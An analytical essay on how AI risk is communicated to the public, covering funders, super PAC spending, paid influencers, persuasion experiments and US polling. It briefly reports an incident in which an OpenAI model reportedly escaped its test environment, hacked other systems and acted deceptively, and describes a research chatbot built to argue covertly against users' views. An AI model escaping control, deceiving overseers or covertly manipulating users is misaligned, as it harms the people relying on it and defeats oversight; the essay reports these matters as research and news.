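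Some sceptics have changed their emphasis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the bestseller *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that changed the world, rather than to a separate species. Readers evidently took "normal" to mean unimportant, because five months later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that it didn't mean mundane or predictable. They also renamed their newsletter, previously called AI Snake Oil, and said they would write less about AI's present effects and more about the medium term.

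Others reject even this label. The education technology critic Audrey Watters argued against it in a November 2026 talk, which she published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). The word "normal" does seem to prejudge the matter, because it makes refusing AI look eccentric when whether to refuse it is still an open question in schools, where her audience works.

### What progress has done to the sceptics' claims

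Claims about what AI can't do have held up worst. By late 2026 AI systems had settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, so a video funded in 2024 to explain that such systems can't really reason is now misleading. This is a serious problem for scepticism as a communications strategy, because viewers who have seen one confident prediction fail may discount sceptics' other claims.

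Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a narrower claim about capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and those whose results are easy to check, where progress has been rapid. Their evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks. In its first results on research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers frontier agents wrote. This is better evidence than an untested argument about what machines can never do, but it is about particular agents, and newer ones may do better. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly, so anyone who uses the finding in a video should give its date.

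Other sceptical claims don't depend on what AI can do, and a proof in mathematics can't refute them:

- **Adoption is slow.** Hospitals, courts and companies take years to change, however good the software is.
- **Companies have a motive to exaggerate.** They still have the motive when a particular claim turns out to be true.
- **A few companies are gaining too much power.** If AI works as well as its makers say, this worry becomes more serious.

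Sceptics weaken the last claim when they tie it to the idea that AI is useless, because each new AI success then seems to count against the claim as well.

*The missing quadrant* bases its position on the claim about adoption. It charts views about AI by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously.

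Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a critic replies that clinical trials take years, so faster drug discovery won't help much. They agree with the critic about the bottleneck but think the critic should also ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. They apply the same reasoning to the dangers of AI. They want society to rely on many defences, not just on making AI systems behave well, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

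This is the most promising basis for a lasting counter-narrative, because it doesn't become false whenever a new model comes out. But bottlenecks limit some effects of AI much more than others. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before it can help patients, whereas an agent can break into a company's network without the company adopting it. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment next year, but a weaker reason to feel safe from cyberattacks. The chart also comes from the announcement of a new research organisation, STABL, whose founders place it in the sparsely populated quadrant. They have an interest in that quadrant looking empty, although they say that others work there too.

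### Foundations that pay for other kinds of criticism

Critics who don't focus on existential risk have their own wealthy funders. Humanity AI (2026), a joint grant-making initiative, plans to spend $500 million over five years. Its ten founding partners are the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard, Doris Duke, Lumina, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. If it spends evenly, that is $100 million a year, about three times the total that known recipients of grants for public communication about AI safety have received since 2021.

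In September 2026 Humanity AI opened a $10 million call for community-led projects, with applications due by 21 October. American non-profits could apply for work on education, on labour and the economy, or on the humanities, arts and culture; extinction was not a listed topic. The call favoured organisations that hadn't seen themselves as having a role in AI. Humanity AI's executive director, Beth Goldberg, hoped for projects that show a better future "with AI or without it".

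The call is only 2% of the initiative's planned spending. It funds work to influence how institutions govern AI, build AI on a community's own terms, and challenge AI that doesn't serve communities, so it isn't mainly for communication. A teachers' group could get a grant to campaign against a product or to build a better one. Most of the money may therefore go to work other than counter-narratives, just as most AI safety philanthropy pays for research.

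Still, the size of Humanity AI weakens the common view that rich donors fund warnings about extinction while critics of present harms have no money. Objecting to the source of donors' wealth is also less useful when the Packard Foundation's money came from Hewlett-Packard and the Omidyar Network's from eBay.

### Political committees

Industry money for persuasion goes mostly through super PACs, American political committees that can accept unlimited donations and spend them on ads independently of candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined election filings and found that the network had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the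 venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. By early November 2026, the committee had spent or passed on about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of that network, has received $40 million from Anthropic and given $24.3 million to three super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to the network. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections. This condition has limited force because a donation that covers a group's other costs frees up money for ads. Public First Action also doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check whose money reached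 the super PACs.

Many of the ads don't mention AI. Koltai's organisation, Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also tailored their ads to their audience. The simpler explanation is that both sides want to elect particular people and use whatever message works best. AI's unpopularity could explain why Leading the Future avoids the subject, but not why Public First, whose position is closer to public opinion, avoids it too. These ads do almost nothing to change what voters believe about AI.

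Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

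Both sides can claim some success in this race. Leading the Future kept a particular opponent out of Congress, though it didn't get a friendlier candidate elected. Public First outspent it by nearly two to one and lost, but Bores later said that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's investigation. Bores had some reason to look for a consolation after losing, but it is at least plausible that $23 million spent on a single primary drew more attention to AI regulation than Leading the Future wanted.

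The networks became much more cautious after that. A few days before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to its contested races. The biggest late exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

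Leading the Future also made its spending harder to follow by routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Paid influencers

Leading the Future's donors are also connected to Build American AI, a non-profit that pays for messages about AI itself. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, based on reporting by WIRED, describes a campaign that pays social media influencers to promote American AI and to warn that China's progress threatens Americans' jobs, data and security. The campaign's message is a short version of the argument from inevitability.

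In November 2026, Model Republic published a larger investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It identifies more than 80 influencers on X who have "likely" taken money to share a series of mostly pro-industry articles, some of which defend selling chips to China. Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, appears to have organised the campaigns. Most of the posts don't disclose any sponsorship, but one was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI.

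"Likely" is an important qualifier because only a few posts can be tied to a named sponsor. Eighty people who share the same links for more than a year may be paid by the same sponsor, but they may also just agree with each other. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, opposes the groups it investigated. Some of the posts defended chip sales to China while Build American AI's influencers were warning about China, which suggests that the industry doesn't have a single message.

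AI safety groups also pay creators. ControlAI has paid established YouTubers for videos, and philanthropists funded the Frame Fellowship and the bootcamp in Berkeley. Paying a creator is not in itself deceptive, but whichever side pays, viewers need to know who the sponsor is and whether the creator was free to disagree, as Hank Green was in his post with ControlAI.

### Comparing the sums

| Funder or campaign | Amount | What the figure measures |
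|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Planned grants over five years |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Donations received |
| AI super PACs on both sides | $79 million | Spending on 68 seats in Congress |
| Public First Action | $40 million | Donations from Anthropic |
| Public communication about AI safety | About $32 million | Known grants since 2021 |
| Protect What's Human, FLI's ad campaign | Up to $8 million | Budget |

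ControlAI isn't in the table because it isn't an American political committee and so doesn't report its campaign spending in the same way.

The funding ratios below are striking in both directions, but none compares like with like. Leading the Future has received three times as much as Anthropic has given to Public First Action, four times the known grants for public communication about AI safety, and almost 16 times FLI's advertising budget. Humanity AI, however, plans to spend four times what Leading the Future has received.

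Some of the figures also overlap, so adding them would count the same money more than once, as happens with regranting in totals for AI safety. For this reason, *Tech Influence Watch*, White's tracker, warns readers not to add up donations, committee funds and election spending. It puts total contributions from the AI and cryptocurrency industries at $526.6 million, which is easy to misquote as AI money alone.

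If Leading the Future received $125 million and finished the election with just over $20 million, it spent about $105 million, more than AI super PACs on both sides spent on congressional races. Staff, state elections and messages outside elections might account for the difference, but the totals don't show how much went to each.

AI industry money also funds both sides of the contest, so describing it as industry against safety is misleading. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president and investors in AI companies, and most of Public First's known money comes from Anthropic. The three-to-one ratio between them therefore compares two parts of the AI industry that disagree about regulation. FLI's campaign is much smaller than either of them, but its ads argue for rules on AI, which most of the super PACs' ads don't. Counting only the money spent on telling the public something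 about AI would make the gap between the industry and its critics much narrower, and might eliminate it.

A spending ratio shows which side can afford more ads, and in how many places at once, but not whether the ads changed anyone's mind. The win rates that committees like to publish don't show this either, because a committee can achieve a high one without affecting any result by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, reported success in about 92% of its races in 2026. But White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

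Losses are hard to interpret too. In the first 12 competitive races with a declared winner, crypto and AI committees together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. But Democrats won control of Congress in the same election (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway, and some may have done better because of the ads. The AI committees' $79 million was less than 1% of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising in the whole campaign. A committee could estimate its effect by withholding its ads from a random selection of similar media markets and comparing the results.

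Campaign spending can also influence legislators without persuading any voters. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against a co-author of the RAISE Act may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody will record that decision. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power in Congress comes from this kind of fear, and that their losses in November have reduced it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future. But its donors can easily afford to replenish its funds before 2028, and a legislator considering an AI bill has to take that into account.

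## What experiments show about messages and beliefs

A randomised experiment can show whether a message about AI changed anyone's mind, which election results cannot. In experiments on AI risk, a few minutes of reading can make people more worried. Similar experiments on other subjects suggest that such effects are much smaller in ordinary life.

### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

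Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Two experiments recruited only Americans, and half the participants in the other were British. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the best-looking results.

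One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

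The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests, and a dash means the article gives no result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
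| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, in Study 2, and it just missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and found no such drop, so the one in Study 2 was probably chance, although a small distraction effect remains possible. Reading about extinction didn't make it people's main worry. In Study 3, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

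A rating scale is a weak test of whether concerns about different AI risks compete, though, because respondents don't have to prioritize. A person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

The critics are mostly worried about institutions like that committee. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. All four effects could happen without changing how much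 ordinary newspaper readers worry about bias, so a survey experiment can't settle whether the argument is right.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings about extinction multiplied, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but the point about ChatGPT is still a good one.

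A better test of institutional distraction would count hearings, bills and news stories about bias or surveillance before and after a burst of news about extinction. September 2026 would be an obvious month to study because Sinha claims that safety concerns hijacked the discussion of AI then. A researcher would still need to estimate how much attention would have gone to bias in a quieter month.

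### Which messages people say would make them act

People can worry about a problem without being willing to act on it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. After 15 questions, a typical respondent had seen every message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids the weakness of the rating scales in the headline experiments, which let respondents rate everything highly.

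Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

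The test had no control group, so it shows which of the 18 messages did best but not whether any of them works. People are also poor judges of what would get them to write to a politician. And three messages are a small sample of what one could say on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, though the other two scored about average. Better writing might also have raised existential risk's low score, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style.

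Their own focus groups also gave some reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message can therefore feel compelling without giving people any reason to contact a legislator. Children may be the safer theme, since all three messages about them did well.

The authors' background in campaigning and communications helps them write realistic messages, but it gives them a professional interest in finding that the field needs different messages. They offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. The first reason fits poorly with the headline experiments, where people who read about extinction became more likely to think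 AI could cause it. But those people were paid to read about it, and people who dislike thinking about death can scroll past such headlines at home.

The two studies are compatible, because a warning about extinction can raise someone's estimate of the danger by a quarter of a point and still be a weaker reason to sign a petition than a warning about their child. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. The answers could have connected the two kinds of evidence, but the short article concentrates on the ratings.

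What people ask for when they act matters most to donors who care mainly about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but their test doesn't show this. For example, a parent could sign a petition against companion chatbots for children without asking for checks on whether new models can escape human control.

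### Audience segments

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. In June 2025 Seismic had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Fifteen questions asked people to place themselves between two opposite statements. The researchers combined overlapping questions into a smaller set of independent scales, so that several questions on one subject wouldn't count several times. Then they modelled the public as a mixture of 20 overlapping clusters:

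p(x) = sum over k of πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

Here p(x) is how common a set of answers x is, and N is a bell-shaped distribution. For each cluster k, πₖ is its share of the public, μₖ is its average answers and Cₖ describes how its members vary around that average. The researchers assigned each respondent to the cluster they most probably belonged to. They chose 20 clusters using a standard criterion that weighs how well a model fits the data against its complexity.

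Five clusters stood out because their members were more worried about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action. The paper recommends concentrating on two of them, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and the "World Guardians". The first group represents about 20 million people across the five countries. They are well educated, follow the news and use AI a lot, but are very worried about its risks. They also protest much more often than other people in their countries.

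These people are probably easy to mobilise, but they may not be the best audience. Someone who already worries about AI and goes to protests may turn up without seeing a video, so showing them one could make little difference. The message test came four months later and used a separate American sample, so it doesn't directly show how either segment responds to messages about jobs or children.

### The Hugging Face incident as a message

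A message about a real event may work when an abstract warning does not. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

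In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Details of the Hugging Face incident came out before the second round, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

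The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the dial readings, so readers can't check how large the effect was. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The incident may explain most of the effect, but a fair test would have given the old and new scripts to randomly chosen groups on the same day.

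Still, the finding is plausible. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about AI and suicide. In both cases people responded to something that had happened. Funders can't control when incidents happen, but they can pay people to be ready to explain them.

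In the first round, participants also supported six policy measures, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is some evidence that a campaign could win rules relevant to extinction risk without convincing people of that risk. But conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

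### Longer texts, a public talk and expert readers

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. They gave people much more to read than headlines. In one comparison, some participants read that nobody understands how large models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Among 718 Americans, the choice of words made little or no difference after one reading session. Describing AI in human terms may still contribute to hype when repeated over years.

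To check that a text could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave another group a packet they called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The 97 people who read it and passed a comprehension test came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed beliefs about humans losing control of AI.

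The evidence that opinions on society changed is very strong. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change and no change, and it favoured a change by about 147,000 to one. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because people answered different questions before and after reading, and everyone got the same questions in the same order. If the second set tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the packet had no effect.

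The survey at Harvard in March 2026 measured how about an hour with an advocate affected people's views on AI existential risk. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him, and 13 minutes of questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin then wrote the paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

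The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from one midpoint to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of even this change came from the arguments. Some people may have given a higher number because, after an hour in the room, that seemed to be the expected answer. The audience was also self-selected, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for change on that question. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

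Experts' views also changed little in an earlier survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work in AI or study it at graduate level. They rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random: a summary of the case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Readers liked Russell's best. One participant complained that their text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

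The study was too small to show that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary for one short passage.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that communicators should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the survey doesn't show whether the worry or the knowledge came first.

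### Campaign ads, op-eds and chatbots

*Effective AI Outreach* concluded from a pilot with 100 people that attitudes to AI risk are "highly tractable". Much larger experiments on other subjects show why a funder shouldn't rely on that conclusion.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* describes 59 experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran over 29 weeks in 2016. They tested 49 ads from the American presidential campaign on 34,000 people and showed a control group a car insurance ad. On average, a campaign ad moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The effects were about the same for attack ads and positive ads, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

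*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that the largest effect in any week was 0.43 points, but the results varied hardly more than one would expect from chance. A consultant who had tested only the ad with the largest effect would have thought it exceptionally effective. Someone who tests a few AI safety videos on small samples and funds the winner could easily make the same mistake.

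Newspaper op-eds did far better in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers gave real op-eds on subjects such as the Amtrak railway and a flat tax to thousands of online workers and to a separate sample of elites, including journalists and congressional staff. They asked both groups for their opinions straight away, and asked the online workers again after 10 and 30 days. About half the effect had faded after 10 days, but little more had faded by day 30, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Two of the three researchers worked for the Cato Institute, a think tank that published 944 op-eds in 2015. Cato paid the participants but let the researchers publish whatever they found.

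The most useful benchmark for everyday persuasion is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For one group, they instructed it to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal version for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Coefficient Giving funded the experiment.

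| Message | Average effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One op-ed, online workers | 0.52 standard deviations | *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* |
| One op-ed, elites | 0.28 standard deviations | *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* |
| One open argument with a chatbot | 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points out of 5 | Velez and colleagues |
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points out of 5 | Velez and colleagues |
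| One presidential campaign ad | 0.05 points out of 5 | Coppock and colleagues |

The campaign ads probably had a small effect because Americans in 2016 already had firm views on Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas few had thought much about Amtrak. Fading or inattention can't explain the small effect, since people answered right after watching. If opinions on AI have hardened since September 2026, the 2024 headline experiments overstate the effect the same headlines would have now.

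### Why effects are smaller outside surveys

In a typical experiment, everyone in the treatment group gets the message. Velez and colleagues expected their chatbot to raise basic income with almost every user, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. The share rose to 60% after they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested conversation topics about money. Even then, basic income came up in only two or three of the average user's conversations.

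Missing the message explains part of the gap between the two chatbots, but not most of it. If quiet persuasion had no effect on the 40% who never encountered it, its effect on the others averaged 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of one open argument, because a passing remark in a chat about household bills is less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

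Attention also affects the results. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the comprehension test, but a YouTube audience includes people who are barely following. Timing inflates the results as well, because participants answer while the five headlines about extinction they just read are fresh in their minds. By the next day they will have seen other news, and perhaps a post calling the warnings hype. Finally, some participants guess what the researchers hope to find and give that answer, though the op-ed effects are hard to explain this way because half remained a month later.

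The gap also appears with other media, including the films and broadcasts that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby describe an earlier study of newspaper stories, which found large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory but only weak evidence of any effect in the field.

Messages in ordinary life also have some advantages over those in a survey. A viewer may follow the same presenter for years, trust them more than an anonymous text, and talk about a video with friends who never saw it. The chatbot experiment tested a version of this kind of trust, since people used the chatbot for a month before it began to argue and came to trust it more. The persuasion still had very little effect. But a chatbot that hides its purpose is quite different from a presenter whose audience has chosen to hear about AI, so the result is a reason to be cautious about survey effects,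 not an estimate of what a good channel achieves.

### The cost of a changed mind

A funder can combine reach, effect and fading into one figure:

cost per changed mind = cost ÷ (people reached × share who take in the message × share who change their view × share of those changes that last)

"Change their view" here means holding an opinion they wouldn't have held without the message, for example, that governments should test advanced AI before its release.

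Purely as an illustration, suppose that a video costs $160,000, about as much as the first AI in Context video, but reaches a more typical audience of 1 million people, half of whom watch enough to follow the argument.

| | Survey-sized effect | Middle case | Small effect that fades fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who take in the message | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share who change their view | 10% | 3% | 1% |
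| Minds changed on the day | 50,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of changes left after a month | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Minds still changed after a month | 25,000 | 7,500 | 500 |
| **Cost per changed mind** | **$6.40** | **$21** | **$320** |

The first column isn't wildly optimistic by the standards of survey experiments, because the open argument with a chatbot moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, twice what the column assumes. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by about 1 point, as the last column assumes. The last column's guess that 10% of the effect lasts is deliberately pessimistic. Half of the op-ed effect remained after a month, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues on attitudes to social media.

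The three columns describe the same video and number of viewers, but the cost differs by a factor of 50. Better data on views or watch time would not narrow that range.

Published estimates are just as far apart. The op-ed researchers estimated a cost of 50 cents to $3 per mind changed, and had heard that an op-ed costs $5,000 to $25,000 to produce and place. At $1 per mind, a $15,000 op-ed would have to change 15,000 minds. A piece in a national newspaper could do that, but only if people who come across it respond much like people who were paid to read it. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods. These figures also come from survey experiments, and traditional methods were easier to use on a large scale.

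The formula gives every persuaded person equal weight, which a funder may not want. Op-eds changed elites' views about half as much as online workers' views, but one persuaded congressional aide could easily be worth more than two persuaded members of the public. The experiment with letters from the future also suggested that people may change their minds without acting differently.

The obvious remedy is to measure each video's effect, but small effects are expensive to detect. If about half of people already hold the view, a simple experiment needs roughly 4,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3 percentage points. Detecting a 1-point change would take about 39,000 per group. At $2 per completed survey, the larger experiment would cost about $157,000, almost as much as the video. Also asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce the number needed, but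 a single creator still couldn't afford the test. A funder with 20 or 30 videos could test them all with the same questions and the same kind of sample, then pool the results, as the campaign ad researchers did. This would give a good estimate of the average video's effect, though it wouldn't reliably identify the best one.

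## Public opinion on AI and when it reaches policy

Experiments measure how a message affects the people who receive it, while national polls show whether the public as a whole has changed its mind. Americans became much more worried about AI between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, and were about as worried in mid-2026. Most want more regulation. But hardly anyone mentions AI when pollsters ask what the country's most important problem is, and politicians have good reason to pay attention to that answer.

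### Concern about AI since 2022

A trend is reliable only if the same pollster has repeated the same question. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. In September, 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The gap probably reflects differences in how the two pollsters worded the question or whom they reached, rather than a decline in concern over the summer of the Hugging Face incident.

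Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has used the same question to ask people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports the results.

| Main feeling | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
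| Excitement | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the change happened between two surveys. Pew ran the first in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the second in the summer of 2023, after the open letter on a pause and the statement on extinction. The numbers hardly moved over the next three years. The latest survey in this series ended on 28 June 2026, so it can't show any effect of the surge in attention that September.

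Gallup and Bentley University ask more bluntly whether AI does more harm than good. These figures are from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Opinion | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (all adults) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good (aged 18–29) | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 75% | 73% | 79% |

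Among adults as a whole, opinion of AI improved and then returned to where it had started, but young adults' opinion has become much worse since 2023. A June 2026 poll seems to contradict this, as it found that concern was lowest among voters aged 18 to 34, at 41%, and highest among those 65 and older, at 73% (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)). But someone can think that AI does more harm than good without being especially worried about it, and young people who vote may differ from those who don't.

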